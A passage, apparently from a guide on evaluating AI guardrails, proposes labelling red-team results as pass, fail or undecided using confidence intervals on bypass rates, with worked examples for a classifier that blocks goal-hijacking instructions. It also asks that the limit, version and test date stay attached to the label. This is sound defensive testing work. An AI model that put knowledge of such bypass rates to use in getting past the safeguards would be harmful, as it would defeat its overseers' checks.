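A third label, "undecided", removes some of this difficulty. With a limit of 20%, a guardrail passes if its whole interval is below 20%, fails if the whole interval is above, and is undecided otherwise. At 45 bypasses in 300 probes, the goal-lock classifier passes. At 6 in 40, the observed rate is the same, but the interval runs from 7% to 29%, so the result is undecided. An organisation may refuse to approve an undecided guardrail, but its managers can see from the label that they might need a larger test rather than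 a new guardrail.

The label should always appear with its limit and conditions, for example: "Pass: fewer than 20% of known hijacking instructions get through on one attempt. Version 2.3, tested September 2026; test again after any change to the model, tools or prompts." A link to the full table lets specialists check the result. On a slide or dashboard, the limit, version and date should be part of the same image as the label, so that nobody can copy the word "pass" without them.
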